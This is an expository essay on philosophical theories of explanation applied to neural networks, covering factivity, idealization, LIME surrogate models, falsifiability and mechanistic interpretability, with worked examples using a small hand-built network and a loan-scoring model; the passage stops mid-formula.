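# Theories of explanation and neural networks: truth, testability, logic, causes and functions

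## What is a theory of explanation, and what is there to explain in a neural network?

A theory of explanation is a philosophical account of what makes something an explanation, as opposed to a description, a prediction or a guess. The modern debate began in 1948, when the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that scientists explain an event by deducing it from laws of nature. Later philosophers proposed many rival theories, several of which still coexist. In recent years the debate has extended to deep neural networks, computer programs that get their behaviour mostly from automatic adjustment on large collections of examples. These programs now classify medical scans and forecast the weather, but their builders often cannot say why a network produced a particular output. Whether anyone can explain what a network does depends partly on the network and partly on what counts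 as an explanation.

### Explanandum, explanans and three families of theory

Suppose a steel ball bearing on a flat table starts to roll. Someone asks why, and learns that a friend has brought a magnet close to it and that magnets attract steel. Philosophers call the thing to be explained, here the rolling, the explanandum (plural explananda). They call what explains it, here the magnet's arrival and the fact that magnets attract steel, the explanans (plural explanantia). *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020), which gives this example, adds that some process, such as a deduction, must connect the explanans to the explanandum. Theories of explanation differ mainly over this connection, though philosophers also disagree about whether an explanans has to be true, a requirement they call factivity.

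Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, sort theories of explanation into logical, causal and functional ones. They wrote for researchers who build language-processing programs. They thought these researchers had mostly treated explanation as something one recognises on sight.

On a logical theory, an explanation is an argument of a certain form. Hempel and Oppenheim's version, the deductive-nomological theory, requires a valid deduction with a law of nature among its premises. For example, magnets attract steel, and there is a magnet beside this steel ball, so the ball moves towards it. Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher tied explanation to unification. On this view, a physicist explains the ball's movement by fitting it into a pattern of argument that also covers compass needles.

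On a causal theory, we explain why the ball rolled by saying what caused it to roll. Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe looked for a physical process that carries some signal or mark from cause to effect. James Woodward's interventionist theory requires no mark. It relies on a pattern of dependence between variables, which we can use to work out how the ball would have moved if the magnet had been farther away.

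Grimsley and colleagues call a theory functional if it defines explanation by what it does for people. For Bas van Fraassen, an explanation answers a why-question, and the right answer depends on the contrast the questioner has in mind. Someone who asks why the steel ball rolled while a glass marble beside it stayed put needs to hear about steel, but if they ask why it rolled now and not a minute ago, they need to hear about the magnet. In psychological theories, which are also functional, the test of an explanation is whether it gives the listener a sense of understanding.

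The word "functional" also has a different meaning in philosophy. A functional explanation cites what a part does for a larger system, or what it is there for, as when a biologist explains the valves of the heart by pointing out that they stop blood from flowing backwards. That explanation is about hearts and does not depend on who is asking. The table of Grimsley and colleagues has no row for functional explanation in this sense, or for mechanistic theories, which hold that an explanation describes organized parts whose activities together produce a phenomenon. Because "functional" has this other meaning, "pragmatic and psychological theories" is a less confusing name for their last family.

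The sorting has a practical purpose. Grimsley and colleagues argue that much of the confusion about explainable networks comes from not saying what sort of explanation is being offered. On their view, an account that its designers meant as causal fails if it supplies only a non-causal regularity. They conclude that networks are hard to manipulate in the controlled way that causal explanation requires, and this conclusion takes Woodward's theory as the standard for what a causal explanation is.

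### Explanations, facts and understanding

In ordinary speech, an explanation is something a person gives, such as a sentence, a diagram or a proof. Some philosophers use the word for whatever in the world the sentence or diagram describes. When a magnet makes a ball roll, Carl Craver counts the magnet and its pull as the explanation of the rolling, whether or not anybody writes it down. On this view, it makes no sense to call the magnet and its pull right or wrong. Craver calls what scientists say and draw "explanatory texts".

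Erasmus and colleagues notice that Craver's view has an odd consequence for neural networks. If explanations are facts in the world, then every network has one simply because the network exists. They think this makes having an explanation too easy, since people who call for explainable AI want somebody to state the explanation. Disputes about whether an explanation of a network is any good are about texts, because only a text can be false, vague or too long to read.

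Erasmus and colleagues separate explanation from understanding, because a reader may not understand a correct explanation. Someone could add the magnet's starting distance, the friction of the table and the laws of motion to the story of the ball bearing. The deduction would be harder to follow but still a deduction, and in their view an explanation never stops being one because it has become more complex. Understanding requires an explanation plus some further condition that depends on the person, so an engineer may understand an account of a network that a radiologist does not. They define interpretation as something one does to an explanation to get another, more understandable one, and interpretability as the possibility of doing this.

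Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, reaches a similar division after combining several existing theories. Beisbart treats an explanation as a kind of argument. On this account, a person who understands why something happened has an explanation that is correct at least in central respects, accepts it with some justification, and can draw inferences from it.

Separating the terms in this way assumes that whether something counts as an explanation does not depend on its audience. A follower of van Fraassen can reply that a list of several million numbers that no listener can use answers nobody's question, and so explains nothing. Erasmus and colleagues respond that one can choose an explanation to suit its audience without defining explanation in terms of the audience. They do not refute the pragmatic view, and say that its supporters could adapt the paper's account of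 interpretation. Their distinction is useful even to someone who doubts their definition, because it separates two complaints that researchers often confuse: that nobody has an explanation of a network, and that the explanation exists but nobody can follow it. They argue that people who see a trade-off between a network's accuracy and its explainability are really making the second complaint.

### The parts of a network

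A neural network performs a long series of simple calculations. Its inputs are numbers that encode data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a scan. Each unit, or artificial neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation for that input. Units are arranged in layers. Each layer works on the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the output, often a probability for each possible label. A deep network has many layers between input and output.

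Weights stay the same from one input to the next, while activations change with the input. A training program sets the weights by running the network on many examples, measuring how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times, and nobody chooses the individual values.

Most networks that process language also contain attention layers. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced these layers in 2015, and they are central to the transformer, the design behind current language models. For each word in a text, an attention layer computes a set of proportions and mixes in information from other words according to them. Researchers call these proportions attention weights. The name is misleading because the network computes them afresh for every input, which makes them activations. A high attention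 weight on a word looks like a reason for the output, and Grimsley and colleagues recount how researchers came to present pictures of attention weights as explanations, although Bahdanau and colleagues had designed the layer for accuracy and had not claimed that it explained outputs.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example with only thirteen numbers to keep track of: four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each (hidden because they lie between input and output), and one final unit. Each input is 0 or 1. Every unit applies the same function, ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero, so that ReLU(n) = max(0, n). If x is the row of four inputs, the network computes

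h = ReLU(xW₁), then k = ReLU(hW₂), then y = ReLU(kW₃),

where h and k are the activations of the two hidden layers and y is the final value. The answer is 1 if y is at most 0, and 0 otherwise. The weights are:

- W₁, with rows (1, −1, 0, 0), (−1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, −1) and (0, 0, −1, 1)
- W₂, with rows (1, −1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 1, 0), (−1, 1, 0, 1) and (−1, 1, 0, 1)
- W₃, a single column with the entries 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99

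Each row lists the weights from one input or unit, and each column lists the weights into one unit of the next layer. For instance, the first unit of the first hidden layer receives the first input with weight 1 and the second with weight −1, so its activation is max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The network computes whether the statements "the first two inputs match" and "the last two inputs match" have the same truth value. The answer is 1 when both pairs match or neither does, and 0 when exactly one pair matches. Four of the sixteen possible inputs cover the different cases:

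| Input x | First hidden layer h | Second hidden layer k | Final value y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

In the last row the weighted sum is −1.98, which ReLU sets to 0. If the −0.99 were −1, the sums of 0.01 would become 0 and the answer would be 1 for every input.

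Geiger and colleagues print the last two entries of W₃ without their minus signs. This must be a slip, because with positive entries the final value for (1, 0, 1, 0) would be 1.98 and the answer would be wrong. They simplified the example from a larger network in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), and that network's output formula subtracts the corresponding terms.

### What there is to explain

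Beisbart distinguishes understanding a network, such as why it forecast a thunderstorm, from using a network to understand the world, such as why the thunderstorm happened. Räz and Beisbart (2022) argue in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* that the two are linked, because a poor understanding of networks limits what scientists can understand with them. There are also several kinds of questions about the network itself.

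The narrowest explanandum is a single output. A patient may want to know why a network graded her mammogram as showing dense tissue, and a reader of the table above may want to know why the answer for (1, 0, 1, 1) is 0. Wider explananda include many outputs. Erasmus and colleagues call one explanation local relative to another when it covers only a subset of the other's explananda. A local explanation can fail when it is extended to more outputs. In the small network, for the eight inputs whose last two numbers match, the answer is 1 exactly when the first two numbers match. Someone who had tested only those inputs might offer this as the rule for the whole network, but it gives the wrong answer on all of the other eight.

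An ability is a wider explanandum still, because it normally extends to cases nobody has tried. Geiger and colleagues connect their example with a psychology task that David Premack introduced in 1983. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the relation within one pair, same or different, also holds within the other. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at this task, but pigeons have not. Children as young as two can do it with some help from symbols. Psychologists want to explain success with objects the subject has not met before, which neural networks can also achieve. A list of sixteen answers would record everything the small network can do, but would not explain how the network does it.

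In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) seek to explain the whole trained system. They object that much research on explainable AI follows a divide-and-conquer strategy, which fails to show how a system works as a whole, and they consider this knowledge necessary for goals such as safety. In one sense, we already have this knowledge. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that anyone who has a network's weights knows all the low-level causal facts about it and can account for every output by doing the arithmetic. They add that such an account usually conveys no understanding of the principles behind the behaviour. Erasmus and colleagues would class this as a complaint about understanding.

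Finally, one can ask why training produced the network it did, or one that performs so well. Erasmus and colleagues describe a system from researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital that sorts mammograms into four categories of tissue density. In testing, it agreed with experts 77 per cent of the time. Erasmus and colleagues would explain that figure by citing the training procedure and the 41,479 mammograms in the training set, neither of which would appear in an account of how the finished network arrived at one patient's result. In clinical use the agreement was 90 per cent, and an account of a single scan would not explain the difference either. This kind of question does not arise for the small network, because its designers picked the weights by hand to solve the task. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also trained a network on the task, and report that looking at its weights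 gave no insight into whether it compares each pair and then compares the results.

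## Must an explanation be true?

Suppose someone says the ball bearing rolled because the table was tilted and balls roll down tilted tables. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the table was flat, and anyone who believed the explanation would try to stop the ball by levelling the table. Factivity, the requirement that an explanation be true, seems obvious in cases like this but less obvious in physics and biology, where scientists explain a great deal with models that contain statements they know to be false. Neural networks raise the same problem because a popular way to explain a network's output is to fit a much simpler model to the network, and nobody believes the simpler model describes the network exactly.

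### Hempel's truth condition

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, set four conditions on an explanation. Two are the deductive-nomological theory's requirements that the explanation be a valid deduction and that the deduction need a law. The explanans must also have empirical content, so that an experiment or observation could test it, and its sentences must be true. The story about the tilted table fails only the last condition.

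Hempel and Oppenheim considered a weaker condition than truth, requiring only that the available evidence strongly support the explanans. They rejected it because later evidence can count heavily against a theory that fit all the evidence of its day. Under the weaker condition, such a theory correctly explained the phenomenon for a while and then stopped doing so. They thought it more natural to say that the theory had never explained the phenomenon, although people once had good reason to think that it did.

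In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel returned to the 1948 paper's notion of a potential explanation, which has everything an explanation needs except that its sentences may be false. The notion covers accounts like the one about the table. Hempel's example is the theory of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. The theory is false, but it offered a potential explanation of some facts about combustion. The notion is also useful for new theories, because a scientist can ask whether a theory would explain something before testing whether it is true. Hempel distinguished truth from evidential support, which comes in degrees and can change.

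Many later theories kept some version of the condition. In *Factive inferentialism and the puzzle of model-based explanation*, Verreault-Julien (2021) lists Craver, Strevens and Woodward along with Hempel among those who require the explanans and explanandum to be at least approximately true. There is a reason not to make this requirement too strict. *Explanation, Truth and Structural Realism* points out that scientists' claims about what the world ultimately contains may be the ones most open to replacement. If an explanation had to get these right, we could not be confident that much of current science explains anything, yet scientists seem to think it contains plenty of successful explanations. The interventionist theory requires truthlikeness but connects truth and explanation differently.

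### The argument from idealization

The case against factivity goes like this:

1. Physicists explain the behaviour of gases with the ideal gas law, and biologists explain changes in gene frequencies with models of infinite populations.
2. These models contain false assumptions. Gas molecules take up space and exert forces on each other, and no population is infinite.
3. The false assumptions are part of the explanans.
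4. So some explanations have a false explanans.

Much of the dispute is about premise 3, which people often leave out. Taylor (2023) notes in *Afactivism about understanding cognition* that if an explanans is a conjunction of statements, a single false one makes the whole conjunction false. A strict defender of factivity could instead reject premise 1 and say that the ideal gas law gives only a potential explanation. But most scientific explanations contain idealizations, so this reply would leave us with very little scientific understanding.

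Elgin (2022) accepts the conclusion in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*. A felicitous falsehood is a misrepresentation that helps people understand something because it is inaccurate. In a finite population, some versions of a gene spread or disappear by chance, which biologists call genetic drift. A biologist who wants to know what the non-random factors do can treat the population as infinite, so that chance has no discernible effect. Drift is always present in real populations, but including it in the model would hide the effects of those factors.

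Gases give a more precise example. Physicists can write the relation between a gas's pressure p, volume V and temperature T as

pV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

where N is the number of molecules, k is a constant, and the terms with B, C, D and so on correct for the forces between molecules. The ideal gas law keeps only the 1. By adding terms, physicists can make the equation as accurate as they like, yet they still use the ideal gas law. For Elgin, this is more than a matter of convenience. Mentioning a correction suggests that it matters, and at low pressure it hardly does. A reader of the full equation would have more information but could easily miss how little of it counts.

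Other philosophers reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Alisa Bokulich holds that many scientific explanations consist of models and that the fictional elements of these models are crucial. One of her examples is Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus in definite orbits. According to quantum mechanics, there are no such orbits, but Bokulich thinks the model still explains. Angela Potochnik traces idealization to the complexity of the world and the limits of human minds. Elgin thinks this makes models sound like crutches, and compares them with telescopes and calculus, which extend human abilities rather than compensate for a defect.

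In *Abandoning Veritism* (2026), Potochnik distinguishes idealizations from the representations they make possible. The ideal gas law is an idealized representation that should be approximately true of the gases it explains, but the idealization it rests on, that molecules exert no forces, does not have to be even approximately true. Similarly, game theory explains how cooperation can benefit everyone involved, whether bacteria or governments, by assuming that strategies spread in proportion to their success. Replacing this assumption with the real genetics of one species would make the account more accurate about that species, but it would no longer show what the species has in common with other cooperators.

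### Two ways to keep the truth condition

Michael Strevens argues that the idealizations are true when read properly. In a passage that Taylor quotes, he says that a physicist who sets the long-range forces between molecules to zero is really making the true claim that those forces make no difference to whether the gas approximately obeys Boyle's law, which relates its pressure to its volume. On this view, an idealized explanation identifies the factors that matter and uses obvious falsehoods to mark the ones that do not.

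Christopher Pincock replies in the journal *Erkenntnis* that scientists do not assert the idealizations they use. They can use a statement they believe to be false to settle, for example, how to interpret a model or which aspect of a phenomenon the explanation is about. They also mean to stay agnostic about many features of what they explain. On this view, the explanation itself contains only true statements, and premise 3 is false. Insa Lawler holds the related view that idealizations help people reach understanding but are not part of what they understand.

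Both replies need a way to separate the true parts of a model from the false ones. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes the standard justification of idealizations, which is that they are harmless because they distort only what is irrelevant to the thing being explained. *Models Don’t Decompose That Way* objects that many of the best scientific models do not divide into true and false parts like this. Taylor adds that people have to agree about which statements are idealizations before they can say what anyone has understood. For example, a biological model of how crows drop whelks to break them open treats all crow flight as horizontal. If two biologists disagreed about whether this was an idealization, they would also disagree about what the model had taught them.

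The gap between the two sides may be small. Le Bihan reads Elgin as saying only that falsehoods give us access to partial truths within models, in which case the value of an inaccurate model still depends on what it gets right. Potochnik reports broad agreement that idealizations help scientists explain and that explanations must meet some standard of accuracy. The remaining disagreement is about emphasis and where the burden of proof lies. Potochnik argues that factivity leaves some things about science unexplained, such as why scientists keep using idealized explanations when they have more accurate ones, and why they want several different accounts of the same phenomenon. The paper does not claim to show that factivity is untenable.

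A defender of factivity can answer that the simpler account is worth keeping because it makes the relevant truths clearer. On either view, the physicist has to be right that forces between molecules make little difference at low pressure. Otherwise the ideal gas law would not explain the gas's behaviour, whether or not the assumption of zero force counts as part of the explanation. The same requirement should apply to explanations of neural networks.

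### How LIME explains an output

A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a network. The best-known method for making one is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. LIME works on one output at a time. It makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by greying out patches of a photograph or changing the salary on a loan application, and runs the network on each one. Then it fits a linear model to the results, a formula that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products. Copies that resemble the original input count for more in the fit. The user sees the weights as a bar chart, or sees the photograph with only the important patches visible.

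Suppose a network scores loan applications from the applicant's income i and debt d, both in tens of thousands of dollars, and the bank lends if the score is at least 25. Nobody at the bank knows what rule the network has learned, but its scores happen to fit

f(i, d) = i × (10 − d).

An applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 5 scores 4 × 5 = 20, so the bank refuses the loan. To explain this, we raise or lower each number by 1, which gives nine applications including the original. (LIME would draw a larger sample at random.) We then look for the linear formula g that makes the sum of

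w × (f − g)²

over the nine applications as small as possible, where w is larger for applications closer to the original. The answer is

g(i, d) = 5i − 4d + 20.

It is the same for any choice of w that treats equally distant applications alike. Each cell of the table gives the network's score and then the surrogate's:

| | Debt 4 | Debt 5 | Debt 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 3 | 18, 19 | 15, 15 | 12, 11 |
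| Income 4 | 24, 24 | 20, 20 | 16, 16 |
| Income 5 | 30, 29 | 25, 25 | 20, 21 |

The surrogate is never off by more than 1, and it leads to the same decision in all nine cases. The applicant would learn that an extra $10,000 of income adds 5 points and an extra $10,000 of debt takes away 4. With $10,000 more income, she would have got the loan.

The surrogate fails far from this applicant. For someone with an income of 9 and a debt of 9, the network's score is 9, which means no loan, but the surrogate's is 45 − 36 + 20 = 29, which would mean a loan. The surrogate also misses how the two features interact. An extra $10,000 of income raises the network's score by 5 points if the debt is 5, but by only 1 point if the debt is 9.

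### Must such explanations be wrong?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations of this sort "must be wrong", and that people should stop using black-box models, whose workings nobody can follow, for high-stakes decisions. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, quotes the phrase and disputes what follows from it. Rudin's argument is that if a surrogate gave the same output as the network for every input, the bank could replace the network with it. If the surrogate gives a different output for some input, it is wrong about the network there. So any surrogate that leaves the bank with a reason to keep the network is wrong about something.

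This is hard to deny, and the loan example supports it. But a surrogate can be wrong about something without the explanation being false. The formula 5i − 4d + 20 is neither true nor false until somebody uses it to make a claim about the network. The claim that the network scores every applicant this way is false. But it is true that the network and the formula agree on which of the nine applications in the table to refuse, and that, when the debt is 5, each extra $10,000 of income raises the network's score by 5 points. A statement about the network can be true without being a copy of it. Rudin's argument rules out only the claim about every applicant.

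A practical worry remains, because the applicant does not know how far to trust the formula, and the bank may not know either. Sullivan cites a 2019 comparison in which the best method reached nearly 85 per cent agreement with the original model, while LIME often did worse. For some tasks, a model simple enough to read directly is as accurate as a network, and Rudin recommends using one where possible. This would be good advice even if surrogates explained networks perfectly well.

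The philosopher Will Fleisher answers the criticism by treating surrogates as idealized models of networks. Some critics call surrogates' explanations rationalizations, meaning plausible accounts that do not report what produced the decision. In Fleisher's reconstruction, the critics argue that a surrogate probably gives little understanding of a network because it computes a different function and does not always match the network's outputs. Fleisher accepts both differences but denies that surrogates therefore give little understanding. The ideal gas law also misdescribes what produces a gas's behaviour and is inaccurate in some conditions, yet students learn something about gases from it.

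Fleisher looks for three signs that distinguish idealizations from plain mistakes, and finds all three in LIME. Its linear model is simple enough to follow. It gives a weight of zero to features that make no important difference, much as the ideal gas law treats the forces between molecules as zero. It also focuses on the pattern that interests the user, usually the effect of small changes, since advice about a slightly higher income is more useful to an applicant than advice about a completely different life. In one well-known case, LIME showed that a program that distinguished wolves from huskies was relying on snow in the background. The program's developers could use this information even though the program did not calculate anything like a linear formula.

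Fleisher admits that the signs are not conclusive, since it is easy to invent a simple but false model, and that different methods often disagree about which features mattered. The defence shows that a surrogate can explain a network without matching it exactly, but not that any particular surrogate does. As Sullivan objects, Fleisher establishes what the methods aim for but not whether they achieve it.

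The ideal gas law ignores the forces between molecules, and physicists have good independent reasons to think that these forces hardly matter at low pressure, because they can calculate the correction terms and see that they are small. When LIME gives a feature a weight of zero, however, the zero comes from a fitting procedure and may only mean that a linear formula could not represent what the feature does. For example, changing any one input to the small four-input network always changes its answer. Yet if we fit a linear formula to all sixteen answers and count them equally, the best formula gives every input a weight of zero and always returns 0.5. Counting cases near the one being explained more heavily, as LIME does, would give all four inputs non-zero weights of equal size.

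### Separating idealization from deception

Sullivan begins with a flawed 2021 model of how nitrogen pollution spreads, made by the Dutch health institute RIVM. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much farther. It therefore overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the institute later dropped the assumption. The ideal gas law also contains deliberate falsehoods, so falsehood alone cannot be what was wrong with the RIVM model.

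Sullivan therefore asks what a surrogate is for, what kind of idealization it is, and why that kind suits the purpose. She also asks what standards it must meet, whether it passes a test of them, and whether the people who receive the explanation understand its purpose and limits. A surrogate can fail on any of these points, or because the answers do not fit together. For instance, a method might be good at suggesting how an applicant could get a loan next time. If the biggest reason for the refusal was her sex, its advice would not mention this, because she cannot act on it. The advice could be correct, but it would mislead her if the bank presented it as the reason for its decision.

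For the tests, Sullivan borrows Strevens's standard that an idealization may distort only what makes no difference. There are several ways to turn this into a rule:

- *Map*: the surrogate gives the same output as the network for every input.
- *Elimination*: if we remove any of the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant, the network's decision stays the same.
- *Prob*: one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold.

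The loan surrogate fails *map* because of the applicant with an income of 9 and a debt of 9. *Map* seems too strict a test of a local explanation. The ideal gas law is wrong at high pressure, but nobody thinks this spoils its explanations at low pressure. *Map* also doesn't test which features the surrogate picks out. *Elimination* is closer to what the user wants to know, and we can apply it to a single decision. The formula that always returns 0.5 fails *elimination* because it implies that all four inputs are irrelevant, whereas setting the first input of (1, 0, 1, 1) to 0 changes the small network's answer from 0 to 1.

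Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested surrogates for *elimination*, but there was indirect evidence that they would do badly. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that they could hide a classifier's most important feature from both LIME and SHAP, a method that uses game theory to divide the credit for an output among the input features. Sullivan concludes that if these methods aim to distort only what makes no difference, they often fail. One remedy is to use several methods together, since attacks designed for LIME did not work on SHAP. But somebody would have to decide what to believe when the methods disagree, and users might find several explanations more confusing than one.

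### How it could work and how it does work

A how-possibly explanation describes how something could have come about, while a how-actually explanation describes how it did. Hempel discusses the how-possibly kind among the pragmatic aspects of explanation. If nobody has checked the table, we can still suggest that a tilt could have started the ball rolling. We can do this without claiming that the table is tilted, so the explanation need not violate factivity. Factivity becomes a problem when someone presents the tilt as what actually made the ball roll.

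Every surrogate that fits well is at least a how-possibly explanation, because it shows one way of getting outputs like the network's. Even a perfect fit does not make it a how-actually explanation. We could get the small network's answers by comparing the numbers in each pair and then comparing the results, or by counting the 1s among the four numbers and answering 1 if the count is even. The two methods agree on all sixteen inputs, so we could not tell from the answers alone which of them, if either, the network used.

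In this case we also have the weights. After the first layer, the activations are the same for (0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1), which contain no 1s, two 1s and four 1s, so the network has not kept a count of the 1s. Its first layer does register whether each pair matches. For the trained network that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues examined, looking at the weights did not establish how it worked, and at that stage comparing pairs was only a how-possibly explanation of its success. This also affects Rudin's argument, because a surrogate that matched a network on every input could replace it but might still misrepresent how it works.

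Perhaps correct answers to what-if questions would be enough. On a view that Verreault-Julien examines, a model explains something if it lets people correctly work out what would have happened had things been different. The objection comes from pendulums. The time T that a simple pendulum takes to swing back and forth depends on its length l and the strength of gravity g:

T = 2π√(l/g), which we can rearrange as l = gT²/4π².

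A student can also use the rearranged equation to answer a what-if question, namely how long the pendulum would have been if its swing had taken longer. But the length explains the time of the swing, not the other way around. A model can therefore give correct answers to some what-if questions without explaining anything. LIME avoids this problem because it changes the inputs and records what the network does. Its results can support claims about how the output depends on the inputs, but not about what happens in between.

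### Departures from truth that an explanation can survive

An explanation that makes a false assumption can still work if correcting the assumption would not change the answer. The ideal gas law, for example, leaves out the forces between molecules. At low pressure, including them hardly changes the predicted pressure, so the law still explains it. At high pressure, the correction is large and the explanation fails.

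The loan surrogate falsely treats income and debt as if each affected the score separately. This is harmless if the applicant asks why the bank refused her and whether $10,000 more income would have helped, because the true formula gives the same answers. But the falsehood matters if she asks how the network arrives at its scores, because she then wants to know how income and debt combine. She could excuse a how-possibly explanation here only if the bank told her it was one.

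An explanation fails if it is wrong about which factors made the difference, however simple or satisfying it is. If a bank refuses an applicant because of her sex but tells her the reason was her debt, its explanation is false rather than slightly idealized.

Small numerical errors are less serious, but how small they must be depends on the decision. For an income of 5 and a debt of 6, the network's score is 20 and the surrogate's is 21. The bank's threshold is 25, so both scores lead to a refusal and the error does not matter. If the threshold were 21, the bank would still refuse the loan, but the surrogate's score would imply approval.

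## What makes an explanation testable?

An explanation can be testable even if it is false. The person who blamed a tilted table for the rolling ball bearing was wrong, and a spirit level would have shown it. A statement can also be true but untestable. "Either a magnet moved the ball or no magnet did" is true whatever happened on the table, so no observation could count against it. In *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation*, Hempel (1945) distinguished empirical statements, which experiments can test, from the statements of logic and mathematics, which need no such test.

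A neural network is a mathematical function, so it is easy to say true but untestable things about it. Suppose the bank in the loan example tells an applicant that the network refused her because her income and debt, put through its weights, gave a score below 25. This is true of every refusal. It would be true even if her debt had no effect on the score, so she cannot learn from it what counted against her.

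### Refuting an explanation, and rescuing it

Hempel and Oppenheim required only that a test be possible in principle. Any explanation from which an observed event can be validly deduced meets this requirement in a weak sense, because the event is one of its observable consequences. But if someone proposes that a table is tilted after seeing a ball roll across it, the rolling does not favour the tilt over a magnet as the explanation. A better test uses a consequence that nobody has checked yet. If the table is tilted, a glass marble should roll too, whereas a magnet would not move it.

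In the 1930s, the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a theory belongs to empirical science only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. No number of steel balls rolling toward a magnet can prove that magnets attract steel, but one that didn't roll toward it would count against the claim. *Popper vs Conventionalism* (2017) quotes Popper admitting that people can always escape a refutation by adding an ad hoc assumption, changing a definition, or refusing to accept the observation. He kept the criterion anyway and proposed that scientific method should rule out such escapes.

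It can be reasonable to adjust an explanation after it fails. One explanation of the small four-input network is that it answers 1 exactly when its first two inputs match, but this fails for inputs such as (1, 1, 0, 1). One repair is to add "except for (1, 1, 0, 1)", but the rule still gives the wrong answer for (0, 0, 0, 1) and would need another exception. Another repair is to reverse the rule's answer whenever the last two inputs differ. This makes new predictions for the seven other inputs whose last two values differ, and all seven are correct.

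Norton (2025), in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, rejects Popper's use of falsifiability to separate science from pseudoscience. One difficulty is that a pseudoscience such as astrology can make testable forecasts that turn out false. For explanations of networks, we can leave that dispute aside and ask what result would show a given explanation is wrong.

### Falsifiability in mechanistic interpretability

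Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's internal parts to work out how it computes its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set four conditions on explanations of this kind in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An explanation must be about the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to things that exist in the network, trace an unbroken chain of causes from input to output, and be falsifiable.

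Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) justify the last condition in a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*. They follow Popper in holding that nobody can prove an explanatory theory true, though a test can show it to be false. They also worry because some explanations of networks have looked plausible and then turned out to be incomplete or unrelated to what happens inside the network. Researchers who state in advance what would refute an explanation are less likely to fool themselves. But falsifiability alone is a weak requirement, because a LIME surrogate also makes testable predictions even though it doesn't describe a network's internal parts.

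Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to be explanatorily faithful. They assume that a trained network has an "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. An explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that it matches this account. In practice, the intermediate values the explanation gives for each layer should closely match the network's activations over some stated range of inputs. They contrast this with behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the outputs match. The claim that the small network counts 1s is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

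To compare a statement such as "the first pair matches" with the network's activations, we need an alignment map, a rule that links the two. One such rule is that the pair matches when the first two hidden units are both 0. A carelessly chosen map could make a bad explanation look faithful.

Two explanations can also survive the same tests. *Evaluating Explanations* describes a case in which Bilal Chughtai and colleagues and Dashiell Stander and colleagues gave apparently valid explanations of the same model, but with inconsistent mechanisms. To choose between such rivals, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list explanatory virtues, properties that they take to be signs of truth. These include accuracy, precision, consistency, unification of many observations and appeal to general laws. They give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness (success with data that nobody had when they devised the explanation)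 and being hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score

hv(E) = log(Acc(E)) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data and k(E) measures how complex E is.

To score the two repairs above in bits, suppose the original rule gives each of its predictions a 90 per cent probability. It makes eight errors over all sixteen inputs, and correcting one of them gains log₂(0.9/0.1) = 3.17 bits. Naming one input out of sixteen takes 4 bits, so each exception lowers the score. Reversing the rule when the last two inputs differ corrects all eight errors, a gain of 25.4 bits. Describing that reversal takes at most about 16 bits, because one yes-or-no mark per input could record any set of reversals.

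The formula gives the common-sense result here, but only by a small margin. If the rule's stated accuracy had been 95 per cent, each exception would have gained 4.25 bits, enough to offset its added complexity. The choice of complexity measure also matters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss three kinds of simplicity (few entities, a short description, a short program) and note that these can rank explanations differently.

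### Predicting new outputs

One test of an explanation is whether it helps somebody predict what the network will do with other inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this test on the explanations that 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave for their own answers. A model might judge whether a patient had heart disease and explain why. Five other models then tried to predict its answer for a patient who differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score was

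(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

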